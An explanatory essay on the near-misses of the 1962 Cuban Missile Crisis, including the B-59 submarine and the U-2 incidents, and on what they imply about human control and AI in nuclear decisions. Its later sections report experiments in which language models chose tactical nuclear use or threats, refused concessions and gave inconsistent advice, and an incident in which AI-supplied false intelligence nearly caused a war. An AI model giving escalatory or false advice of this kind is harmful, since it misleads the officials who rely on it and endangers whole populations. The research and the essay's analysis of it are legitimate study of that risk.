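# The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 in Arguments About AI Risk

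## What happened in October 1962, and which incidents could have started a war?

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation in October 1962 between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly shipped to Cuba. Its acute phase lasted thirteen days, from 16 October, when President John F. Kennedy saw photographs of the missile sites, to 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Historians generally agree that the world has never come closer to nuclear war. People who write about AI governance and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) often cite the crisis, usually for its near-misses, or events that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Declassified records support some of these near-misses, but the evidence for at least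 one is largely a single veteran's memory.

### The thirteen days

Khrushchev had several reasons for sending the missiles. In 1961 the United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, kept asking Moscow for weapons to deter a second attempt. Deinema and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Two Faces of American Power*, add that Soviet officials wanted to offset the American lead in nuclear weapons and to gain a bargaining chip over West Berlin. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts roughly 26,400 US nuclear weapons against 3,300 Soviet ones, and only about 42 Soviet intercontinental missiles. US files on covert operations against Castro, which began to come out in 1989, have strengthened the case that defending Cuba was the main motive.

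Washington learned of the missile sites late. The U-2, a high-altitude US reconnaissance aircraft, could have photographed them earlier, but no U-2 crossed central Cuba between late August and 14 October. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that gets government records declassified, published papers in *U.S. Planned for Military Occupation of Cuba* (2017) that attribute the gap to caution among senior officials. China had just shot down one U-2, Moscow had protested about another over Sakhalin, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to long flights over Cuba.

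Once Kennedy had the photographs, he gathered a group of advisers, the ExComm, which leaned at first towards an air strike but within a week favoured a naval blockade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, kept arguing for the strike. On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade, which his government called a quarantine, to begin on the 24th. He also warned that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union. US forces worldwide went to an alert level called DEFCON 3. On the 24th the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for nuclear war. Norris notes that it stayed there until 21 November.

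In the public settlement of 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to dismantle the missiles and ship them home under United Nations verification, and Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw the American Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. His officials denied this for years, and his former aide Theodore Sorensen admitted only in 1989 that he had cut the deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. On 30 October Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak party leader that the two sides had been "truly on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

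### Saturday 27 October

A deal had looked close the night before, because Khrushchev's letter of October 26 had asked only for a pledge not to invade Cuba. *“Black Saturday” Threatens a Calamity*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that on Saturday morning he also demanded the removal of US missiles from Turkey. The situation worsened during the day. Times below are in Washington time. Most come from records that the National Security Archive (2008) published with the journalist Michael Dobbs and from the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*, which records the Joint Chiefs' discussions. The exact time of the order to fire comes from Space Daily, which follows Dobbs's book.

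| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| After midnight | USS *Oxford*, a US listening ship, picks up Soviet air-defence radars near Havana |
| 4:00 a.m. | Captain Charles Maultsby takes off from Alaska for the North Pole in a U-2 |
| 9:00 a.m. | Radio Moscow broadcasts the demand about Turkey |
| About 10:00 a.m. | Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 enters Cuban airspace; the ExComm meets |
| 11:16 a.m. | A Soviet general orders his crews to destroy Anderson's plane; two missiles hit it three minutes later |
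| 11:56 a.m. | Soviet fighters take off to intercept Maultsby, who crosses the Soviet border within minutes |
| 12:29 p.m. | Fighters from a second Soviet base attempt an interception |
| 1:41 p.m. | Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, learns of Maultsby's flight and telephones Kennedy |
| 2:03 p.m. | The Joint Chiefs hear that Anderson is overdue |
| 2:25 p.m. | Maultsby lands in Alaska |
| Evening | Robert Kennedy privately offers the Soviet ambassador the withdrawal from Turkey; US ships force up the nuclear-armed Soviet submarine B-59 |

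### Anderson's U-2 over Cuba

Castro expected an American attack at any hour. On Friday evening he went to Soviet headquarters at El Chico and persuaded the generals to switch on their air-defence radars. The *Oxford* detected the signals within hours. SAC sent Anderson up anyway, although commanders cancelled three other U-2 missions planned for the same day.

His route took him over the US naval base at Guantanamo, on Cuba's south-eastern coast. A Soviet unit had just moved nuclear cruise missiles to a position 15 miles from the base. The National Security Archive quotes a later account by Leonid Garbuz, the deputy commander of Soviet forces in Cuba. He and Stepan Grechko, who commanded the air defences, thought the plane had photographed their missile positions. They tried several times to reach their superior, General Issa Pliyev, but could not find him, and there was no time to consult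 Moscow. Pliyev had asked the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, more than once for permission to shoot at US spy planes and had never received an answer. Grechko thought briefly and announced, "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves."

Moscow had not approved the shot. According to HistoryNet, its orders were to hold fire unless attacked, though some officers in Cuba believed they had a little leeway if they sensed an attack coming. Malinovsky reported to Khrushchev the next morning in Ivanov and Malinovsky (1962), *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*. He gave the plane's route, the time and the motive, which was to keep the photographs out of American hands, but did not name the officer who had decided to fire. His rebuke to Pliyev was apparently mild: "You were too hasty." Moscow has not released the text of that message, so the quotation comes from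 Russian sources who had seen it. Garbuz was recalling his own part years later, but the memorandum supports his account of the motive.

The Americans could detect the Soviet radars and knew that Anderson's plane was missing. A US aircraft circling Cuba even picked up the fire-control radar that meant the Soviets were taking aim, but its crew had no way to warn him. The Americans could not tell that two generals in Cuba had ordered the shot on their own, because a shot ordered by Khrushchev would have looked the same from the White House.

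According to the Historical Association's *Black Saturday* (2010), declared US policy was to attack at least one surface-to-air missile site if a U-2 was shot down. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reminded Kennedy that he had agreed to this. Kennedy hesitated. On the tapes quoted by History News Network, he first wanted to find out whether Havana was claiming responsibility. That evening, according to the summary record at the JFK Library, he ordered the next day's reconnaissance flights to go without fighter escort and put off the decision about returning fire until he knew whether the shooting continued. Bundy's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* adds that Kennedy would also wait for replies from Khrushchev and the acting UN Secretary-General. A possible deal gave him reason to wait. Taylor told the other chiefs that the president was "seized with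 the idea of trading Turkish for Cuban missiles". But Kennedy had only postponed the retaliation, and a second shoot-down on Sunday would have made another delay much harder.

In a better-known version, the retaliation almost happened by itself. Deinema and Leydesdorff, following the CIA photo analyst Dino Brugioni, write that General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, readied fighters to destroy the missile site and that a frantic call from the White House stopped them. The notes of the Joint Chiefs' meeting cast doubt on this. When Taylor asked that evening whether they should take out a site, LeMay said no, "We have little to gain and a lot to lose." He had spent the same day pressing for a full-scale air attack on Cuba by Monday at the latest, but he opposed a single raid that would leave the Soviet missiles intact and invite a reply. The notes are a selection written out by hand in 1976,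 so they cannot rule out that pilots stood ready earlier in the afternoon. Still, they draw on transcripts of the meeting, while Brugioni's book dates from 1990, so the story of the frantic call needs more support.

### Maultsby's U-2 over the Soviet Far East

Maultsby's U-2 was collecting radioactive air from Soviet nuclear tests, a mission unrelated to Cuba. Both superpowers were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere that month, and SAC was sending U-2s to the North Pole to sample the air. Nobody had thought to stop these flights during the crisis. According to a second set of documents from the National Security Archive (2008), neither the White House nor the Pentagon's leaders were paying attention to them, and Maultsby's own commander did not know that he had gone. Halfway to the Pole, the northern lights dazzled him, and he could no longer fix his position by the stars. At about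 the time he should have been landing in Alaska, he flew into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula.

The Soviet fighters had orders to shoot him down but could not climb to his altitude. SAC followed much of the chase by intercepting Soviet air-defence traffic, but its officers could not tell Maultsby what they knew because the eavesdropping was secret. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip, which put him on an easterly course. His fuel ran out as he left Soviet airspace, and he glided for nearly an hour to an airstrip on the Alaskan coast.

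Two American F-102 fighters had meanwhile taken off from Galena, in Alaska, to escort him and to meet any Soviet fighters that followed. They carried nuclear-tipped Falcon air-to-air missiles, each with a yield of about a quarter of a kiloton, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that they had no other weapons to fight with. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* gives the likelier explanation, which is that the squadron had replaced its conventional weapons with nuclear ones earlier in the week, when it went to DEFCON 3. The Council attributes the arming to DEFCON 2, but that level applied to SAC. So no political leader chose to send nuclear weapons towards Soviet fighters that day. The missiles were on the aircraft because of a worldwide alert, local commanders launched the aircraft for a sensible reason, and McNamara heard about the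 lost U-2 only after it had left Soviet airspace. Kennedy commented, "There is always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word."

Soviet radar operators saw an American military plane come in from the north and fly some 300 miles into their territory, at a time when war over Cuba seemed likely. Khrushchev told Kennedy in his letter of 28 October that such an intruder could be "easily taken for a nuclear bomber" and might push his side to "a fateful step". But he wrote this afterwards, as a protest during a negotiation, and it does not show that anyone in the Soviet command took the plane for a bomber on the day. An order to shoot it down would not show this either, since one would expect the same order for a spy plane. The better-documented danger is that an American pilot could have fired a nuclear missile at a Soviet fighter in a clash near the Bering Strait.

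One popular story about McNamara is unreliable. In a 1975 interview, General David Burchinal described him running out of a meeting and yelling that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The two governments didn't set up the hotline, a direct link for use in a crisis, until after this one was over. The Joint Chiefs' notes record that McNamara said he must tell Rusk at once, left, and came back five minutes later.

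### What an invasion would have met

On Saturday afternoon the Joint Chiefs recommended a major air strike on Monday 29 October, with an invasion seven days later, unless there was proof that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. More than 100,000 US troops were preparing, according to HistoryNet. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if nobody used a nuclear weapon, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

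US planners underestimated the Soviet force in Cuba, which numbered almost 43,000 troops. As late as February 1963, the Office of the Historian's *Report prepared for the Executive Committee, February 5* estimated that 17,000 Soviet personnel remained after 5,000 to 6,000 had left, which implies a peak of about 23,000, little more than half the real number. US officials were further off on the ground combat units that an invader would have fought first. They estimated these at about 1,200 men until mid-November, when the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, November 13* raised the figure to about 4,000.

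The larger error concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range arms for use against troops, ships and bases. The following warhead count comes from Soviet documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published in English. Its total matches the 158 given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Soviet weapon | Warheads | What US intelligence made of it |
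| --- | --- | --- |
| R-12 medium-range missile | 36 | Assumed that warheads were present, never found them |
| R-14 intermediate-range missile | 24, which stayed aboard ship | Did not detect them |
| FKR cruise missile, range 111 miles | 80 | Took the missiles for conventional coastal defences |
| Luna short-range rocket | 12 | Photographed a launcher by 25 October, discounted nuclear warheads |
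| Il-28 bomber | 6 | Knew of the bombers, did not detect the bombs |

Ninety-eight of these were tactical. McNamara learned of them in 1992, from a Soviet general at a conference in Havana.

The number of these weapons is more certain than whether Soviet officers would have fired them. To the best of the Archive's knowledge, the officers could not launch the R-12s without codes from Moscow, but no similar safeguard existed for the tactical weapons. A draft order of 8 September would have let Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, use the tactical weapons against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, maintained that commanders had received the same authority orally before they sailed. On 27 October, Malinovsky cabled Pliyev that nobody was to use the tactical weapons without an order from Moscow.

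The National Security Archive's editors read that cable as a sign that Moscow feared exactly such use, and conclude that Soviet troops would in all likelihood have fired nuclear weapons in a first salvo. Norris writes more cautiously that desperate soldiers might have fired them. The commanders would have been under a plain prohibition by the time any invasion began, but two of them had gone beyond their orders on the same day as the cable, when they could not find their superior and thought that time was short. A landing under heavy air attack would have reproduced those conditions many times over. In a memorandum of 2 November, Taylor told Kennedy that US forces would answer any nuclear attack on the invasion "at once in overwhelming nuclear force", aimed at military targets.

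### False alarms and a disputed launch order

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the wrong klaxon, the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills and believed that war had begun. The base commander telephoned Duluth, and an officer drove his car onto the runway with its lights flashing to stop them. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed the episode, and Air Defense Command records confirm that the service changed its klaxon system afterwards, so the incident is well attested. Soviet observers would have seen nothing. Sagan thought the danger was that a US interceptor might shoot down a US bomber, because the interceptor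 crews did not know the bombers' secret routes.

Deinema and Leydesdorff call a missile test the most dangerous incident. Three days into the quarantine, SAC launched an intercontinental missile across the Pacific from Vandenberg, in California, on a schedule that Kennedy had approved before the crisis. By then SAC had armed other missiles at the base for war. Norris confirms that nine of them joined the war plan during the alert, aimed at what the plan called the Sino-Soviet bloc. A Soviet observer could not have told from the launch site whether the rising missile was a test missile or an armed one. But Deinema and Leydesdorff offer no evidence that anyone in Moscow noticed the launch, and without it, it is hard to defend ranking the test above two U-2 incidents in which Soviet forces fired or gave chase.

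The Okinawa story is by far the weakest. John Bordne, a former Air Force missileman, told it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015). He said that in the early hours of 28 October, crews on the Japanese island received a coded order to launch their nuclear cruise missiles (32 in all, in History News Network's version), and a captain named Bassett held them back until the order was cancelled. The *Bulletin* printed this with the proviso "if borne out as true". The most frightening part, about a lieutenant who told his crew to go ahead, rests on Bordne's hearing one side of a telephone call, according to the passage in Behind the Black's *The Okinawa missiles of October*. Ota (2025), in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, also reports the order, despite vehement denials by the US military. Four other missileers told a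 *Stars and Stripes* reporter that it could not have happened, according to a letter from him posted by TAC Missileers (2015), a veterans' group. Norris's tally is another reason for doubt, since it lists 16 missiles of this type, the Mace, as the whole Pacific Command's contribution to the war plan. No document confirming the order has come to light, and an argument about accidental war is safer without this story.

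### Who was giving the orders?

McNamara insisted thirty years later that no significant military action had taken place without a decision by the president. In *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, the historian Serhii Plokhy calls the belief that leaders are fully in control of a nuclear crisis an illusion. Deinema and Leydesdorff's argument makes some sense of both positions. They argue that most of the dangerous things the US military did were implied in orders the president had given, but that he and McNamara did not know what those orders implied.

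Their explanation starts from how politicians and military officers talk. Politicians expect to revisit a decision when something new comes up. Officers treat an order as binding until a superior cancels it, and the order comes with plans and rules that few civilians have read. Before the quarantine began, the Navy's chief, Admiral George Anderson, told the ExComm that his ships would fire at the rudder of any vessel that refused to stop, and Kennedy agreed. When Anderson later prepared to do so, McNamara forbade it, and the two men quarrelled bitterly because each thought the other was breaking an understanding.

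The argument fits the Vandenberg test, the nuclear missiles on the F-102s, and Maultsby's flight, which was part of a routine programme that nobody had remembered to suspend. SAC's move to DEFCON 2 also came down the chain of command. Documents in the National Security Archive's Pentagon collection show that LeMay proposed the higher readiness on 22 October, Taylor approved it, and the Joint Chiefs sent the instruction the next day. But SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, sent the order to his forces uncoded, so that Soviet listeners could understand it. Standard procedure was to encode such orders, and Deinema and Leydesdorff read the open transmission as a deliberate provocation.

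Deinema and Leydesdorff studied only the American side, and the one fatal shot of 27 October does not fit their pattern because Grechko's decision to fire did not result from a forgotten instruction from Khrushchev. Grechko had orders to hold fire, but he could not find his commander, and the minister had never answered the request for permission.

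## Did Vasili Arkhipov prevent a nuclear launch, and what does the case show about human control?

That same Saturday evening, another Soviet officer, Valentin Savitsky, had a nuclear weapon and could not reach his superiors. He commanded B-59, one of four diesel submarines that Moscow had sent to Cuba with a nuclear torpedo each, and US ships were trying to make it surface. Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo. There is only thin evidence for the popular account, in which a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, saved the world by formally refusing his consent to fire. Arkhipov seems to have done something else, and that changes the lesson for AI.

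### Ord's version and where it comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives this account in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. A US warship dropped practice depth charges, small explosives used to signal submarines to surface. B-59's ventilation had failed, the temperature inside ranged from 45°C to 60°C, and men were passing out from carbon dioxide. Savitsky had no radio contact and thought war might have begun, so he ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, which was about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. He needed the agreement of the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, and got it. That would have been enough on the other three submarines, but Arkhipov, whom Ord calls the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard B-59, so Savitsky needed his consent too. Arkhipov refused and talked Savitsky into surfacing.

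Ord concedes that Savitsky might not have gone through with the launch even if Arkhipov had agreed. But he thinks a nuclear strike on the American ships would most likely have led to nuclear retaliation and then to full-scale war.

Much of the detail matches *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the leader of the submarine's radio-intercept team. Orlov describes the heat, the fainting men and about four hours of explosions beside the hull, and reports that Savitsky shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". In Orlov's ending, however, Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no firing key or vote, and in his account Maslennikov does not agree to fire.

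The crew had some reason to think they were under attack. On 24 October Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the surfacing signals. Peace News reports that B-59 received it before diving, but according to the National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet commanders told interviewers that they never received it. John Peterson, a US officer who took part in the hunt, later acknowledged that the signaling charges might have sounded very different to the men below.

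### The danger after surfacing

The National Security Archive (2022) puts the critical moment later, after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. Savitsky climbed the conning tower, the raised structure on top of the hull, with Arkhipov and a signalling officer. American aircraft flew low over them with searchlights on and fired past the boat. Savitsky believed the war had started and called for an urgent dive and for the crew to ready torpedo number one, the nuclear one, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

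This sequence comes largely from a 2012 interview by the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya with Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded another of the four submarines. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, remembered it differently. Peace News, summarising Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, reports that in Leonenko's version Savitsky went down to the control room and ordered the crew to aim the torpedo at a destroyer, the USS *Cony*. The signalling officer got stuck coming down behind him. Arkhipov, still outside, saw the *Cony* flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour and shouted down to stop the preparations. The crew then closed the torpedo tube doors, so in this version the order had gone much further than Ketov believed.

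### What the witnesses could know

Orlov was aboard, a 25-year-old senior lieutenant on his first long submarine voyage. He was plotting the American ships with the navigator, which may have put him near the captain, though he does not say where he stood when Savitsky shouted. He did not see what happened on the tower. His story first appeared 33 years later, in 1995, through the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. He was an intelligence specialist whom the submariners had not welcomed, so he had less reason than they did to protect the brigade's reputation. His account is also more credible because, as Burr and Blanton (2002) report in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he saw the main danger as an accident among exhausted men and failing machines rather than an unauthorised launch. They also report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky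 would have given such an order.

Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was the best-placed witness but said the least. By 1997 he was the only surviving eyewitness to Savitsky's reactions on the tower. That October, in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) attacked the 1995 newspaper story as an attempt to blacken the Soviet navy. He described aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead, more than 300 cannon shells, and searchlights that, in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, "blinded the people on the bridge". He said the commander could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

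In his talk, Arkhipov left out his own part and used the word "nuclear" only when he quoted the newspaper's headline. The Archive's editors think the talk implicitly confirms that Savitsky could have used the torpedo. It confirms the shock and the risk of a dive, but not that Savitsky called for the weapon. Arkhipov had come to defend the navy's reputation, so one can't infer much from what he left out.

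Ketov was on B-4, so his account must be second-hand, and he gave it almost fifty years later. If he was one of the commanders who doubted Orlov in 2002, he had changed his mind by 2012. But the commanders had tried to suppress the story for decades, and Ketov was now telling it against his own side's interest. He also gave Savranskaya a draft of the report that the commanders wrote in December 1962, which mentions no incident on B-59. The Archive's editors infer that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. That may be right, but the commanders could also have left it out because there was little to report.

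Leonenko and the navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, were aboard but did not see the exchange on the tower. According to Peace News, both agreed with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the boat was still submerged, and both remembered him then changing his mind. If Leonenko is also right about an order on the surface, Savitsky gave the order twice.

Some of the best supporting evidence is American. The log of the destroyer USS *Beale* records the practice depth charges and the surfacing on the evening of 27 October. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the *Cony*, remembered the blinding flashes of incendiary devices that a patrol plane dropped for its cameras, and his captain telling him to apologise by signal lamp. Slaughter had no stake in the Soviet navy's dispute over its honour. He could not know what Savitsky said, but he confirms that there was a message for Arkhipov to read.

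### Did three officers have to agree?

Arkhipov's veto depends on a rule about how many officers had to agree to a launch. Orlov does not mention such a rule, and the Archive's editors leave it out of their 2022 account. Sources that give a rule disagree. Ord says that the other submarines needed two officers to agree, while B-59 needed three. *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (National Geographic, 2016) says that every captain needed the consent of all three senior officers on board, but it presents this as the usual account and calls the details controversial. Peace News also gives the number as three, without naming a source.

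There is some evidence that the rules were quite different. On B-130, another submarine that the US Navy was pursuing, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo's security warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Burr and Blanton take this from a book by Peter Huchthausen, a US Navy veteran of the crisis. The National Security Archive reports that the captains also had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. Neither rule gives Arkhipov a vote or would have allowed Savitsky to fire, since he had no contact with headquarters and none of the witnesses describes a hole in the hull.

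Russia has not declassified its main records of the submarine operation, so a written rule requiring three officers to agree to a launch may still turn up. Until one does, the simpler explanation for Arkhipov's influence is that he was a senior officer standing where he could see the signal.

### How close was a launch?

Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published accounts of the confrontation and found many contradictions. He concluded that nobody deserves to be called the man who saved the world, and that the peaceful outcome was not luck. Voorhees is a lawyer who had already argued, in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*, that there was no real danger of war in 1962 because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both determined to avoid one and strong enough at home to do so. The historian Sergey Radchenko, writing more cautiously in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and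 abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes the B-59 story as resting on contradictory oral history and endorses another historian's view that the chance of Savitsky's actions starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Shumkov's behaviour on B-130 fits this view. After the security officer's warning, he told his subordinates that he had no intention of using the weapon, because "we would go up with it if we did".

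Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive said in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world". Peace News now makes a weaker claim, that Arkhipov played a key role but the story is more complicated than the one it used to tell.

Voorhees's argument about the two leaders does little to settle the matter, because a captain out of radio contact could act without either of them. Soviet officers had shot down Anderson's U-2 that morning without Moscow's approval. The contradictions are a better objection, but they mostly concern when Savitsky gave the order and how far it was passed on. Orlov, Leonenko, Mikhailov and Ketov all say he gave it. Before a launch, the crew would still have had to finish preparing the torpedo, and Savitsky would have had to stay angry long enough to fire it. Firing it would have created a serious danger of escalation. Burr and Blanton write that the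 United States would have responded with nuclear weapons, and its aircraft carriers carried nuclear depth charges. On this evidence a launch looks unlikely, but not unlikely enough to dismiss.

### Is a human decision enough?

People who apply Arkhipov's case to AI conclude that a human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Most nuclear powers accept this in principle. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions.

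If Savitsky had been the only senior officer aboard, human control would have meant control by a man who was exhausted, half-blinded and convinced that the war had begun. Arkhipov had been through the same voyage and the same searchlights. If Ketov and Leonenko are right, the difference was that Arkhipov was still on the tower, where he could see the signal lamp, while Savitsky was on his way below, where he couldn't. Arkhipov also had the standing to call a captain back.

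So the case may be stronger evidence for having a second approver with a better view than for relying on human judgement in general. Adding another person is not enough. In Ord's version, the political officer had heard the same explosions as Savitsky and agreed to fire. Grechko and Garbuz are a better-documented example. They had the same information, discussed shooting at Anderson's U-2, and went ahead.

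A machine would not necessarily have done worse than Savitsky. A lock that needed a code from Moscow would have prevented a launch, because no code could have reached the submarine. But a system that decided for itself whether the submarine was under attack might well have counted the gunfire and explosions as an attack.

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that today's AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war even while people remain nominally in charge, because AI can shape what leaders see and deliver it faster than they can absorb it. Some of that information will be false, like the intelligence about a Chinese ship that led to the September 2026 incident described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). On B-59, Arkhipov could look at the Americans for himself. If two officials rely on the same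 AI-written summary, the same error can mislead both, so the second official adds little protection.

Slovic and Lin also doubt that accurate information would be enough. In a survey experiment they describe, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike that would end it sooner. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, and when it would kill 2 million, 27.6% of a separate group did. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. When people later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40% because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

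The survey respondents were members of the public, and a president with advisers might choose differently. The full study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), concludes only that people have no single, predictable approach to nuclear weapons, and that one shouldn't assume leaders will avoid using them in a deep crisis. That is a problem for any policy that relies on a human decision without addressing how the human reaches it. If an AI system drafts the options, it also determines which alternatives the human compares.

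### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two sets of experiments from 2026 give some idea of what language models choose when they play a leader or give advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match, from a list of 30 that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

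| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from a small sample. Each model held 14 places in the tournament, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so the figures for tactical use are 12, 11 and 9 out of 14. All-out war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2's two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. Only the player whose action was replaced knew about it. Kennedy was in the opponent's position on 27 October, when he could not tell whether Khrushchev had ordered the shot at Anderson's plane.

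Time pressure seems to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. He was more struck that none of the three models ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender, even when losing. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the real crisis.

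Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions instead of whole games. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. They gave each version five times to each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. This produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use at rates from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

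The gap between 1.9% and Payne's 79% is smaller than it looks, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. A player with an independent 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about a quarter of 16-turn games, the average length. Payne's models still did so much more often, probably partly because they had a contest to win and an opponent that also escalated.

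For an official seeking a model's advice, the benchmark's most useful finding may be that all five runs of the same question agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when the country in question was North Korea, and three of them chose those options more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. An official could get a different recommendation by asking again or by describing the crisis in more alarming terms.

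These experiments do not show what a model would do with real weapons, or what a government would do with a model's advice. The models in Payne's tournament had no population to lose, and he had told them what sort of leader they were. The tournament also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more restrained in the same game. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. They also warn that nobody would use these systems by having them choose from a fixed list of answers. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, have since replaced the American models tested, and the rates may not hold for them. Most nuclear powers say they will keep a human between the model and the decision, but neither experiment tested that arrangement.

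## Was survival luck, and what does it show about the danger from AI?

Many people conclude from the near-misses of October 1962 that the world survived by luck, and some draw the same lesson for AI. They are right that the peaceful ending is poor evidence that the danger was small. But it is no evidence that the danger was large either, so the case for that has to rest on the incidents themselves. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI, but the probability of disaster in 1962 can't be used as an estimate of the probability of disaster from AI.

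### The argument from luck

Several incidents within a few days, most with unrelated causes, could each have led to war. Some ended harmlessly because of details that nobody had arranged for safety. Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to reach Maultsby's U-2, and Arkhipov happened to be on B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines. A dangerous system would therefore often have produced the same peaceful outcome as a safe one. Peace had a 99% chance if the risk of war was 1 in 100, and still a 67% chance if the risk was 1 in 3. Someone who at first considered the two figures equally likely should end up only about 60% confident in the lower one.

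McNamara credited luck most bluntly in the Carnegie Endowment's *Four Miscalculations Almost Equaled One Nuclear War* (2001). He recalled often calling this the best-managed crisis of the past 50 years, but now said that war was avoided "solely" because "we were lucky". He blamed misjudgments on both sides. Moscow and Castro expected an American invasion, which he said neither he nor Kennedy intended, and Washington assumed that the Soviets would never move nuclear warheads outside their own country. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he called Kennedy and Khrushchev wise, but said that events were slipping out of their control and that it was luck that they acted in time. He told the filmmaker Errol Morris that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro had all been rational and had still come close to destroying their societies.

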